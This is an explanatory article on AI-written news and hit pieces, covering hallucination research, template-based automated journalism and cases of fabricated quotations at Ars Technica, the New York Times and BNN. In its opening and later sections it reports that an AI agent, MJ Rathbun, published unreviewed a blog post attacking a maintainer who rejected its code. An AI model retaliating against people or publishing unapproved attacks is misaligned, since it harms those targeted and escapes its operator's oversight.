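# AI-written journalism and hit pieces: deceptive and defamatory articles produced by language models

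## What an AI-written article and a hit piece are

An AI-written article is a news report, blog post or commentary written by a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece. Many such articles are harmless. Some contain invented facts or carry the name of a reporter who does not exist, and a few are hit pieces, used to damage someone's reputation. For example, an AI program called MJ Rathbun published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, of prejudice and insecurity after he rejected its code. The AI Incident Database dates the post to 11 February 2026. Shambaugh replied the next day on The Shamblog with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), where he wrote that the post mixed guesses about his motives with made-up details.

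### How a language model writes an article

A person gives the model a prompt, which is the text it has to continue or respond to. The prompt for an article may be a single line asking for 500 words on last night's council vote to close a library, or it may include notes, documents and a house style. The model calculates each piece of text's probability of coming next, for every piece in its vocabulary. A piece is usually a word or part of one. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. An article takes several hundred rounds. This procedure does not rule out planning. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside one of the company's Claude models as it wrote a rhymed couplet and found that it had candidate rhyme words in place before it began the second line.

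In this loop, facts get into the article because the prompt contained them or because the model's training text made some continuations likelier than others. The model does not look anything up. It will usually copy a vote count given in the prompt. Without one, it can still produce a plausible count, along with a councillor's name and a quotation from an angry resident, because news reports usually include such details. A false statement or invented quotation that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Many current systems can search the web and add what they find to the prompt, which helps when the answer is online.

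Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. They trace such errors first to the statistics of training. Take a pool of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and use the model's own probabilities to sort the true from the false. The rate at which the model writes falsehoods then has a floor:

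error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which is normally small after the first stage of training. Ignoring the small terms, a model that missorts 10% of the pool will produce errors at least 20% of the time. Models sort worst when facts follow no pattern. A birthday, for example, can't be worked out from a name, and each right date has 364 wrong alternatives. For such facts, the same reasoning gives a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of all birthdays wrong.

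That applies to the model before developers refine it. Refinement could in principle teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while admitting ignorance scores zero. The people whose judgments guide later training also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

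It is less clear how far developers can fix the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof has limited relevance to journalism because it doesn't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary news stories, and a model that always answered "I don't know" would never invent a quotation. Claude has had some training towards answering that way. Anthropic's researchers found an internal circuit that makes it decline to answer by default, and a signal for familiar names that switches the circuit off. The signal works properly for the basketball player Michael Jordan, but it can misfire when the model recognises a name and has no other information about the person, and the model then makes something up. When the researchers forced the signal on for an unknown "Michael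 Batkin", Claude quite consistently answered that he plays chess. Half-familiar names are common in local news. For this reason, and because of the rule about facts that occur only once, models are probably more likely to invent things about private people with a thin public record than about celebrities.

An ordinary chatbot returns its text to the person who asked for it, and that person decides whether to publish it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts so that it can act without a person approving each step. The model's output includes commands, such as searching a site or publishing a page. Software carries them out and adds the results to the prompt, and the model continues from there. The operator who set up and ran the agent MJ Rathbun later described such an arrangement in an anonymous statement on The Shamblog. The agent had its own accounts, scheduled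 its own tasks and kept a blog, and the operator did not review the post about Shambaugh before it appeared. A simple script can publish generated text that nobody has read, but an agent can also pick the subject, research it and respond to what happens next.

### Hit pieces, defamation and deception

A hit piece is a published article intended to damage a named person's or organisation's reputation, whether or not its statements are false. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries defines *hit piece* more narrowly, requiring information that only appears to be true. Its entry for *hatchet job*, a related term, has no such condition and covers strong, often unfair criticism intended to do harm. The wider definition of a hit piece is more useful for generated text because a model can search a person's public record for true, unflattering facts about as easily as it can make up false ones, and people can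 lose their jobs over either.

A hit piece is hard to define by its purpose when a program wrote the article and nobody asked for it, because people may disagree about whether software has purposes. One solution is to judge purpose from the article itself, by whether it names a target, gathers only what counts against them and urges readers to condemn them. The post about Shambaugh meets that test.

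Defamation is a legal term for a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, published to others, that harms their reputation and for which someone is legally at fault. The Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation*, a guide to US law, excludes pure opinion and true statements, however damaging. Negligence can be enough to establish fault when the target is a private individual, so a publisher can defame someone by accident. For example, an AI-written court report that attributes one man's conviction to another man of the same name may well be defamatory, even though nobody meant any harm. An accurate exposé of a man's old bankruptcy, ordered by his business rival, is a hit piece but not defamation.

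A misleading article leaves readers with a false belief on any subject, intentionally or not. Many philosophers reserve "deceive" for the intentional cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. On the traditional definition, deceivers intentionally cause a belief that they know or believe to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson requires only that the belief is false and that the deceiver causes it intentionally without believing it to be true. Suppose Michael doesn't know whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. He has deceived her by Carson's definition but not by the traditional one. Philosophers still disagree about which is right, and the answer matters for a publisher who puts out thousands of generated articles unread, with no view on whether any given article is true,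 and wants readers to believe all of them.

Deception can also concern something other than what a statement says. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a speaker who tells the truth in a fake accent. Similarly, in deceptive authorship, someone intentionally gives readers a false belief about who or what wrote an article. The most obvious method is an invented byline, with the name, photograph and biography of a reporter who does not exist. A real editor can have the same effect by signing generated text without disclosing its origin, if readers will take it for the editor's own reporting. Whether that is deception depends on what the publication's readers have reason to expect.

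### Three separate faults

An article can be false about a person, about who or what wrote it, or about events. Someone who is the subject of a false claim can demand a correction or sue. An article that misrepresents its authorship misleads readers even when every sentence is accurate, but it usually gives no individual a similar grievance. A report of an event that never happened, such as a flood, also misleads readers, though anyone who lives nearby can check it. A sentence may be false in more than one of these ways, as when an article reports that a mayor took a bribe at a meeting that never took place.

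Schemes for classifying bad information tend to leave out authorship, so it helps to consider it separately. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* classifies information by whether it is false and whether it is meant to harm. Misinformation is false but not meant to harm, disinformation is knowingly false and meant to harm, and malinformation is genuine but shared to do harm. A truthful hit piece counts as malinformation. An accurate article under an invented byline fits none of these categories, because its content is genuine and nobody means harm by it.

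Suppose a website publishes such an article, a correct report of the library vote, under the name of an invented journalist, Laura Pennick, "municipal reporter since 2011". The count and the closing date are right and nobody's reputation suffers, so only the byline is false. But it misleads readers into thinking that someone with years of experience followed the council and can answer for the story. Readers who trust the next Pennick article because this one was right are relying on the track record of a reporter who doesn't exist.

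A real journalist might have a language model turn her interview notes into a profile of a local builder, then sign the result without checking it. The profile might quote the builder as admitting, "We cut corners on every job," when he said nothing of the kind. The byline is genuine, but the article contains a falsehood about a person. It is not a hit piece, because the journalist had no wish to harm him, but the quotation could still injure him. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about quotations allegedly altered by a human writer, the U.S. Supreme Court described two ways a fabricated quotation can injure the person quoted. It may attribute an untrue factual claim to him, here that he does shoddy work, or make him look bad for having said it, here as a man who is casual about cheating his customers. The justices also observed that self-condemnation can carry more force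 than criticism from somebody else, because people seldom admit to such things falsely. Under the ruling, an altered quotation is legally false only if the change makes a material difference to the meaning, so if the model had only corrected the builder's grammar, he would have suffered no legal injury.

An unsigned post that calls a headteacher "a coward and the dullest mind in the county" is a hit piece with none of the three faults. Nobody can prove either insult false, the post describes no events, and it omits the author's name rather than inventing one. But an opinion can still be defamatory if it implies false facts. Digital Media Law Project's *Opinion and Fair Comment Privileges* gives the example of a writer who says that, in their opinion, a woman called Carol must be an alcoholic. On its own, the remark suggests that the writer knows damaging facts about her, and it can be defamatory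 if those facts are false. It is safer if the writer first says, truthfully, that they saw her with a beer in her garden on five weekday afternoons, because readers can then judge the inference for themselves. If the post also said that "in my opinion" the headteacher has good reason to fear an audit, and the school's accounts were in order, it could well be false about a person. If its author had a model rewrite it in forty versions, each in the voice of a different parent, the insults would still be opinions, but the authorship would be false.

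### Who intended what

Readers can rarely tell from an article's wording what anyone meant by it. The builder's false confession could have reached print in four different ways, and which one occurred affects who is to blame and what might prevent it from happening again.

The falsehoods may be unintentional. Someone may have asked a model for help, and no one caught its hallucinations, as with the journalist above. This also happened in coverage of the matplotlib affair, when the technology news site Ars Technica withdrew an article containing AI-fabricated quotations, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

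A publisher seeking money seldom intends to harm the people in its stories. *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists*, an overview from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes a company that ran thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". Such a business deliberately deceives readers about who wrote its articles, while its false statements about people and events are by-products it has not tried to prevent. The overview also includes outlets that let fake journalism through because of poor editing and outlets that were fooled by clever fake writers. When an outlet was fooled, whoever supplied the article intended the deception.

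A client who orders a hit piece uses a language model much as an earlier client would have used a ghostwriter. The aim is to harm the target, and true material serves as well as false if it is damaging. The client, the person who writes the prompt and the publisher may be three different parties, and the publisher may not know that anyone ordered the article.

Finally, an agent may publish an attack without instruction. Its operator may have configured it carelessly and left it unsupervised, but did not choose the target or ask for the article. Shambaugh thinks this is the most likely explanation of the post about him. It is also the hardest of the four cases to prove, since anyone who ordered an attack would have good reason to blame the software. Caution is also warranted because 404 Media reported that a great deal of human activity was passed off as impressive AI behaviour on Moltbook,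 a social media platform for AI agents.

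## Template-based automated journalism and what language models changed

For decades before language models could write articles, news organisations used template-based automated journalism, in which a program follows rules to fill prewritten sentences with values from a database. Weather forecasting came first. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) describes an early system that took wind speed, temperature and precipitation from a forecasting model, ranked them by whether they passed set thresholds, and described the result using about eighty prewritten phrases. Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg did something similar with company figures, for clients who pay for speed. In the 2010s the method spread to general newsrooms. Its record there helps distinguish the problems language models created from those that already existed.

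### How a template system works

The program starts from structured data, meaning facts already sorted into labelled fields, as in a spreadsheet. A football result might have fields for the two teams, the score and the goalscorers. The program can't report an event that nobody has recorded in this form, which rules out most interviews, council debates and investigations.

The program then uses rules to select what the story is about. Diakopoulos (2019), in *Automated Content Production*, calls this stage document planning. The program lists everything the data could support and ranks the items by newsworthiness, using criteria people chose. More elaborate systems also pick an angle, such as "heroic individual performance" or "came out of a slump" for a sports report. A rule for the heroic angle might apply whenever one player scores three goals and the team wins by one. Programmers have to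 spell out things any fan knows, such as that the baseball team with the most runs wins even if the other team had more hits.

Next the program chooses its sentences. The simplest systems have one sentence per fact, with gaps for the numbers, and Diakopoulos compares them to the word game Mad Libs. Others choose among several versions of a sentence and vary how they refer to people, so that a footballer is first called by his full name, then by his surname and then "the 25 year-old". A last pass fixes the grammar, for example by making verbs agree with their subjects. The program then sends the article to the publisher's content management system, where an editor approves it or the system publishes it automatically.

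### An earnings report built from five fields

The Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, has published automated stories about company earnings since 2014 and still does. Associated Press' *Netflix Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026) is a recent one. Its last lines credit Automated Insights, the company whose software generated the story, and Zacks Investment Research, which supplied the data. Most of the story depends on five fields:

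- profit: $3.4 billion
- profit per share: 80 cents
- analysts' average forecast of profit per share: 79 cents
- revenue: $12.56 billion
- analysts' average forecast of revenue: $12.57 billion

Readers can roughly infer the program's rules from the wording of the published stories. The opening sentence has slots for the company's name, the day, the quarter and the profit, and the next has one for the profit per share. The program then subtracts the forecast from the result. For profit per share, 80 − 79 = 1, which is positive, so the program selects a sentence saying that the results "topped Wall Street expectations". For revenue, 12.56 − 12.57 = −0.01, which is negative, so it adds a clause saying that revenue "did not meet Street forecasts". The shortfall was less than a tenth of one per cent. A reporter might have called that result in line with expectations, but the program has no such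 option, or at least did not use it here.

The same rules produced different stories about other companies. In Associated Press' *Fiserv* (2025), about a payments company, profit fell short of the forecast and the story reported that results "did not meet" expectations. Revenue fell short too, so the next comparison begins with "also". Fiserv had reported two figures for profit per share, $1.46 and an adjusted $2.04 that left out one-time items, so a rule has to determine which one to compare with the forecast. Associated Press' *Loews* (2025), about an insurer, has no sentence on forecasts, presumably because the forecast field was empty. As *Automation at The Associated Press* explains, the angle of each story comes from comparisons that a computer can make.

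A program like this cannot add a reason for Netflix's results or a quotation from its chief executive. It can include only information for which someone has provided a field and a sentence.

### The record at three news organisations

On 30 June 2014, Poynter (2014), the news site of a US journalism institute, reported AP's plan to automate earnings stories. AP's reporters had been writing about 300 of these a quarter. Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, AP's announcement, said software could raise that to as many as 4,400, each 150 to 300 words long. Staff would check every story at first and move to spot checks once they had dealt with any problems. Output grew more slowly than the announcement suggested. White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, a later AP update, put it at a little over 3,000 stories a quarter in early 2015. AP also estimated that automation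 had freed about 20% of the time staff had spent on earnings reports.

AP also reported fewer mistakes. Lou Ferrara, then one of its managing editors, told the Columbia Journalism Review guide that the error rate in earnings stories had fallen from about 7% to about 1%, mostly because the software did not make typing errors or transpose digits. This is AP's estimate of its own product, but it is plausible because computers copy numbers reliably. The total number of faulty stories may still have risen, from about 21 a quarter (7% of 300) to about 30 (1% of 3,000), because AP published more stories. The guide also found that a web search for corrections to Automated Insights stories listed thousands of examples, most of them minor, such as the wrong city for a company's headquarters.

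The Los Angeles Times built its own system, Quakebot. Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the paper, told Beaujon (2014) that he started work on it after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. The US Geological Survey (USGS) emails automatic alerts when it detects an earthquake. If the magnitude was high enough to be newsworthy, Quakebot wrote a short post, added a map and notified the copy editors that a draft was ready. An earthquake woke much of Los Angeles at 6:27 one morning in March 2014. Schwencke found the draft waiting and had it online by 6:30. The post ended with a note that "this post was created by an algorithm written by the author".

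Schwencke also wrote the code for the paper's Homicide Report, which turned coroner's records into a brief item on every killing in Los Angeles County. The print edition had covered only about a tenth of the county's nearly 1,000 homicides a year, usually the most sensational. The automated items corrected that bias, and crime reporters used them as leads for fuller stories.

The Washington Post introduced Heliograf, which combined data with language templates, at the Rio Olympics in August 2016 (Poynter, 2016). Heliograf produced around 330 articles and 600 alerts during the games, according to *The Washington Post rolls out automation for the Olympic Games*, though other counts are lower. The Post then used it for elections and school football. Digiday's *The Washington Post's robot reporter has published 850 articles* gives the total for the first year. About 500 of those articles covered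 the 2016 election and drew more than 500,000 clicks in total, or roughly a thousand each. That is a small audience for a national paper, but the Post would not have assigned a reporter to most of these races. About five people worked on Heliograf full-time after it was built.

### Two errors and their causes

On 21 June 2017 the Los Angeles Times published a Quakebot story about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake at Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. USGS staff had been correcting the earthquake's location in their records. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the notification software misread the year as 2025 and sent out an alert with the old earthquake's details. Quakebot filled its template from the alert. The paper soon retracted the story and explained on Twitter that "The USGS alert was incorrect", according to Claims Journal (2017).

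An error in one field, the year, caused the false story. The alert described an earthquake eight years in the future, and Quakebot seems to have lacked a line of code comparing the event's date with the current date, which would have rejected the alert.

Human review does not always catch such errors. In May 2015, sensors in northern California picked up waves from large earthquakes off Alaska and Japan, and USGS software misidentified them as several local ones. Quakebot drafted stories on three, and an editor published each one. USGS seismologists had quickly deleted the false events, but a separate fault kept the deletion notices from reaching subscribers. The Columbia Journalism Review guide points out that the editor could have checked Twitter. A USGS account that counts tweets containing the word "earthquake" showed none per minute for the false alarms and 56 for the real earthquake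 off Japan.

AP's error of 15 July 2015 came from a share split. Netflix had just replaced each of its shares with seven new ones, so each new share was worth a seventh as much. AP's automated story had the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", as Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* reported. It compared a profit of 6 cents per new share with a forecast of 32 cents per old share. Put both on the same basis and the result reverses:

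32 cents ÷ 7 ≈ 4.6 cents, which is less than 6 cents

Netflix had beaten the forecast. Fortune (2015) did the reverse calculation, multiplying 6 cents by seven to get 42 cents per old share, compared with a forecast of 28 cents. The two outlets used different forecasts, but Netflix beat both.

The story also reported that Netflix shares "have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year", a sentence that Business Insider's *Humans* quoted. This statement and the earlier false one both omitted the same factor of seven. Each old share had become seven, so although the share price was 29% of its January level, an investor's holding was worth 0.29 × 7 = 2.03 times its January value.

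Ferrara said that day that AP did not yet know where the error came from. Splinter suggested that the data feed still contained the old forecast, while the Columbia Journalism Review guide later attributed the error to an algorithm that failed to account for the split. Either way, a programmer could prevent a repeat by dividing older per-share figures by the split ratio.

AP's human-written story on the same results also needed a correction about the split. Liedtke's *Correction* records that the story had dated the split to the previous week, although trading in the new shares began only that Wednesday. Software with a faulty rule will repeat its mistake for every company that splits its shares until someone notices, whereas a reporter who gets one date wrong may well get the next one right.

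### Partisan sites posing as local news

AP and the Los Angeles Times told readers which stories a program had written, but other publishers used the same technology to make a political operation look like a local newsroom. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, found at least 450 sites in one such network and described them in Columbia Journalism Review's *Hundreds of 'pink slime' local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019). "Pink slime" is a nickname for cheap, mass-produced local journalism. The sites had names like East Michigan News and Hickory Sun and rarely disclosed who was behind them. The researchers connected them through shared servers, page designs and the tracking codes that sites use to count visitors, one of which appeared on 138 sites.

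An organisation called Metric Media had set up 189 of the sites within the previous year. Over two weeks starting on 26 November 2019, the researchers collected more than 15,000 different stories from them. About a hundred, or less than 1%, had a human reporter's byline. The rest cited automated services or press releases. Many stories ran on several sites, and the total including copies was more than 50,000, or about 19 a day for each site. The automated stories drew on sources such as census data, campaign finance filings and local petrol prices. They included political articles, some quoting Republican officials who called the impeachment of President Trump a witch hunt.

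Even if the petrol prices were all correct, the sites misled readers about the publisher. A steady supply of routine local stories made each site look like a working newsroom and gave the political articles a credibility they would not have had on a campaign's own site. The Tow Center said it was unclear how effective this was. The network kept growing, to more than 1,200 sites by August 2020.

The researchers traced the network to the businessman Brian Timpone, whose earlier company Journatic had used some of the same methods, combining cheap automated stories with work by human writers. In 2012 Journatic faced a national scandal over fake bylines, invented quotations and plagiarism. It changed its name to Locality Labs the next year and ran many of the sites that the Tow Center found.

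### Template text and generated text compared

The main differences are these:

| | Template text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Where the facts come from | Fields in a database | The prompt and patterns in the training text |
| What it can state, and about whom | Prewritten kinds of statement about people in the database | Almost any statement about anyone |
| Typical error | A wrong value or missing rule, repeated until someone fixes it | An invented detail, which may change with each attempt |
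| Cost of an article about one target | High, because someone must first write the template | Close to zero |
| Human voice | Only wording that people wrote in advance | Most styles, on request |
| Tracing an error | Usually possible, to a field or a rule | Difficult unless the error was in the prompt |

Private individuals appear in template text. Klackspark, a Swedish site that Diakopoulos describes, publishes automated reports of about a hundred words on every local football match in the province of Östergötland, down to the lowest divisions. When a girl scored ten goals in one game, the software alerted the newsroom, and a reporter rang her for an interview. A template could have produced a report of the ten goals by itself, but not an accusation that she had bribed the goalkeeper, because the match data has no field for bribes and nobody had written a sentence about one. A language model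 could produce that accusation from only her name and a prompt, and might add a bribe to an article about match-fixing even if the prompt did not mention one.

Even with that restriction, templates can harm the people they cover. If a court database had the wrong name in the defendant field, the resulting story would be false and possibly libellous. But a template system can only make accusations that its designers anticipated, and someone can review the whole list before the system starts. No such list exists for a language model. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* describes an AI-written local news story claiming that the district attorney of San Mateo County, California, had been charged with murder. A template system could have published that claim only if a database of criminal charges had listed the district attorney as a defendant.

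The difference in cost comes from how each system spreads its expenses. For either one, the average cost of an article is

F/n + c

where F is the cost of setting the system up for a type of story, n is the number of articles of that type and c is the cost of producing each one. Suppose an earnings template takes 200 hours to build. At 3,000 stories a quarter, AP would publish 120,000 in ten years, and the setup would come to six seconds of work per story. A template for attacking one particular person would produce one article, so all 200 hours would go into it, and a human writer would be far cheaper. With a language model, F is close to zero for the user, because the developer has already trained the model and the user only writes a prompt. An article about one person then costs about as much as an article about any other subject.

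The Columbia Journalism Review guide calls template text technical and boring, although that matters little to investors who only want the figures. Templates can vary in tone, but someone has to write the sentences for each tone in advance. In 2014 Automated Insights produced more than 300 million personalised match reports for players of Yahoo's fantasy football game, and its software could report the same result cheerfully to one reader and sympathetically to another. A language model can write a first-person essay in the voice of a freelance journalist without anyone writing its sentences beforehand. Gazetteer SF's *Chattered glass* describes how a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard placed dozens of articles with outlets including Wired and Business Insider, as an example of how AI helps fake writers sell fake stories.

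When a template story is wrong, someone can check each value against the database and then examine the rule that selected the sentence. Running the program again on the same data will normally reproduce the error. A language model may give a different answer each time, as in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, where a model gave three wrong birthdays. An investigator can sometimes still find the cause, for example when the false statement was in notes or web pages in the model's prompt. If the model made the statement up, there is no faulty entry to find. Researchers at Anthropic connected one kind of fabrication to particular circuits inside Claude, but a newspaper preparing a correction does not have tools like theirs.

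Programs that learned to write from large collections of text already existed in research by 2019, when Diakopoulos warned in a chapter that newsrooms might be slow to adopt them because they could "introduce unpredictable errors". Newsrooms had good reason to care about such errors, since they publish under their own names and have to correct their mistakes. The errors matter less to a publisher that hides its identity and does not issue corrections.

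### Whether generated text differs in kind

Someone could accept everything in this comparison and still regard language models as better templates, with more flexible sentences and a lower price. The case for a difference in kind runs as follows:

1. A template system can make a statement about a person only if a database contains the relevant value and someone has already written a sentence for that kind of fact.
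2. A new accusation against a particular person rarely meets both conditions. Somebody would have to write the accusation first, and the template would then save no work.
3. A language model can write a specific and readable accusation against any named person without a database entry or a prewritten sentence.
4. It can do this at about the same cost per article for one target as for a thousand.
5. If one technology can do something that another cannot do at any scale without a person doing the essential work, the two differ in kind.

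It follows that, for attacks on individuals, generated text differs in kind from template text.

The factual steps are fairly secure, but the definition in the fifth is easier to dispute, because a sufficiently general template, such as "[name] secretly [verb] [object]", can be used to accuse anyone of anything. Even then, whoever fills in the slots makes up the accusation and the program adds only the word "secretly", whereas a language model can supply the accusation itself.

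Metric Media's sites misled people about who ran them, and Journatic used fake bylines, years before language models could write a convincing article. Language models made false authorship cheaper and improved the prose, which is a difference of degree, even if a large one. But the automated stories that the Tow Center describes were about things like petrol prices and census figures, and its examples of attacks on political opponents on Metric Media's sites are quotations from politicians. The argument that language models introduced a new kind of deception therefore holds for accusations against individuals, but not for fake newsrooms.

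People have always written smears, and a person could write anything about someone that a language model can. A model is faster and cheaper than a hired writer, and using one leaves no writer who could later talk to a reporter about the job. Those advantages matter to a client, but they don't make the article a new kind of thing. Some critics would add that the hard part of a smear has always been getting people to read it. They are right about attacks that someone orders, and their objection shows that models differ in kind from templates but not from human writers.

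Language models can produce accusations that nobody intended. In a traditional smear, a person thinks of the accusation. Human reporters can also accuse the wrong person by accident, but they generally start from something real, such as a misheard name or a misread court record. A hallucinated accusation does not need that starting point. Unlike a template error or a traditional smear, it can be published without anyone having believed it, wanted it or even thought of it before the model wrote it.

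Many current systems tie a model to structured data. A newsroom can give a language model one row of a database and instruct it to use nothing else. Diakopoulos expected some combination of templates and statistical methods to be the most promising route. A 2013 Thomson Reuters research system extracted templates from example texts and picked the best one for each new sentence, so the wording was more varied but people had still written all of it. If a language model kept strictly to its data, its articles would have most of the safety of template text, and the third step of the argument would not apply to them.

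An instruction is a weaker restraint than a template, though. Heliograf reported that Landon had beaten Whitman 34–0 in a school football game. Given only that score, a language model might add that Landon won in front of a packed home crowd, because match reports often mention the crowd. A publisher can catch this by checking every claim against the data before publication, but this requires building some of the rules that the model was meant to replace.

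An automated article can use its data accurately and still be false if the data is wrong. In March 2026 the Sacramento Bee's website carried an automated earthquake bot's reports of several California earthquakes that never happened, including a magnitude 3.7 earthquake off Santa Cruz County. SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026) traced the reports to false alarms in the USGS notification system, which had also caused Quakebot's errors eleven years earlier. USGS quickly removed its erroneous notices, but the Bee's posts were still online when SFist wrote about them. These are the kind of errors template systems make, and SFist could trace them easily because the bot relied on a public feed.

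The objection accurately describes careful newsrooms, so the argument doesn't apply to much of today's automated news. But the publisher has to connect the model to data, and the same model can produce articles without it. Someone who wants an article accusing a neighbour of theft has no reason to connect the model to a database of convictions. A publisher with no database can also use the model to produce a hundred local stories by morning.

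## False statements about people that nobody intended

When a language model invents something about a person, it usually does little harm until somebody publishes it. In early 2026, Ars Technica and the New York Times both unintentionally published invented quotations, even though they employ professional editors. In a worse case, in Ireland in 2023, a story about a sexual misconduct trial carried the photograph of a man who had nothing to do with it.

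### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

On Friday 13 February 2026, two days after the AI agent's post about Scott Shambaugh, Ars Technica ran a story about the affair under the names of Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor. The story cited Shambaugh's blog and quoted him several times, though he had not spoken to Ars. It had him predicting that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace" and warning that false material about someone could enter "a persistent public record". Shambaugh had written neither sentence, and on The Shamblog he called them "nice quotes" that never existed.

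The quotations were false, and they appeared in a story about a man who was complaining of made-up details. But they did not make him look bad, and they were close enough to his real opinions that he might have struggled to show any legal injury.

Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotations from his blog, and that it made up plausible ones because it could not open the page. His blog blocks the programs that AI companies use to copy web pages. Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* details the account Edwards gave on Bluesky that Sunday. Edwards said he had been working from bed with a fever and had tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, to pull verbatim passages from the blog for an outline. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why,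 and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". He said that he and Orland had written the article themselves and that Orland had no role in the error.

The two accounts are mostly consistent, since a blocked page would explain why the first tool failed. They differ on whether ChatGPT ever had the text of the blog. If it did, it may have produced a fair paraphrase that Edwards mistook for quotation; otherwise, it hallucinated the sentences. Only the chat log could settle this. Either way, Edwards relied on ChatGPT for Shambaugh's exact words, even though it generates likely wording.

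Ars pulled the story later that Friday, according to 404 Media. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later, but Friday is probably right, because a reader's comment on The Shamblog reproduces a message from an Ars staff member announcing on Friday afternoon that the story was down. On Sunday, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher posted a note admitting to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and calling them a "serious failure of our standards". He apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. Ars already prohibited publishing generated material unless it was labelled and there for demonstration, and Fisher wrote that a review of recent work had found no other breaches.

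Readers left more than 1,300 comments under the note. On 27 February Aurich Lawson, the site's creative director, closed the thread, announced that the review was complete and promised a guide to how Ars does and does not use AI. By the next day Edwards's staff biography was in the past tense, and Dupré confirmed that Ars had fired Edwards. He had been an AI reporter and acknowledged the irony.

### A summary in quotation marks

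The New York Times made a very similar mistake two months later. On 14 April 2026 it published an article about Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, by its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff. The article quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of the opposition Conservatives, on members of parliament who had switched parties. He had supposedly said in a March speech that if "these turncoats have any shred of integrity left," they should resign that night and fight by-elections the next day. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* records that the quotation also ran in print, on page A7.

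Poilievre had not said this. An AI tool had summarised his views and put the summary in quotation marks. Press Gazette's *AI in journalism* (2026), the British trade publication's running list of such mishaps, prints the false quotation beside the real one that replaced it. In the real one, from an April speech, Poilievre argued that when a member switches parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". He was proposing a new power for voters, but the false quotation had him demanding that particular people resign at once. The tool had changed both his tone and what he was asking for, while the invented quotations from Shambaugh had changed neither.

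A reader called Iris appears to have caught the error first, replying to Stevis-Gridneff on Bluesky the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a repost of an article by the journalist Michelle Cyca. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days after that reply, and conceded in an editors' note that "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." It also withdrew the word "turncoats" in a sentence of the note quoted by Willison (2026).

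On 12 May the Times reminded its freelancers by email not to submit anything containing AI-generated material. *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, described the timing as odd because a staff member had written the Carney article. A Times spokesperson said the email was unrelated to recent events.

### The wrong man's photograph

In October 2023 a broadcaster faced charges of sexual misconduct in Ireland, and legal restrictions prevented the press from naming him. On 11 October a news site called BNN Breaking published a story headlined "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct". The version on MSN, Microsoft's news site, showed a photograph of the wrong man, Dave Fanning, a well-known presenter at the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The man on trial was later acquitted.

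MediaPost's *AI Garages*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that BNN had used an AI chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's article. People in Ireland who used Microsoft's Edge browser could see BNN's version on MSN for hours. It was removed on 12 October, after Fanning's solicitor contacted Microsoft.

It is less certain how the photograph got there. Fanning's lawyers told the High Court they believed that an AI program for collecting news stories had malfunctioned, according to The Journal's *Dave Fanning files defamation case over publication of news story*. The paraphrase may have been accurate. It included the detail that the broadcaster's identity was "withheld due to legal restrictions", and only the picture pointed to Fanning. Perhaps software searched for an image to match the words "prominent Irish broadcaster" and, with no name in the text, had nothing to rule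 him out. A human picture editor would have had a reason not to use any broadcaster's face, because the law forbade identifying the defendant.

Microsoft could have known that BNN was a poor supplier. In January 2023, nine months before the Fanning story, a researcher who posts as Conspirador Norteño publicly showed that much of BNN's coverage consisted of lightly reworded articles from mainstream sites. The researcher also described a simple way to detect the copying by computer. Pixel Envy's *BNN Breaking Was an A.I. Sham* quotes the warning.

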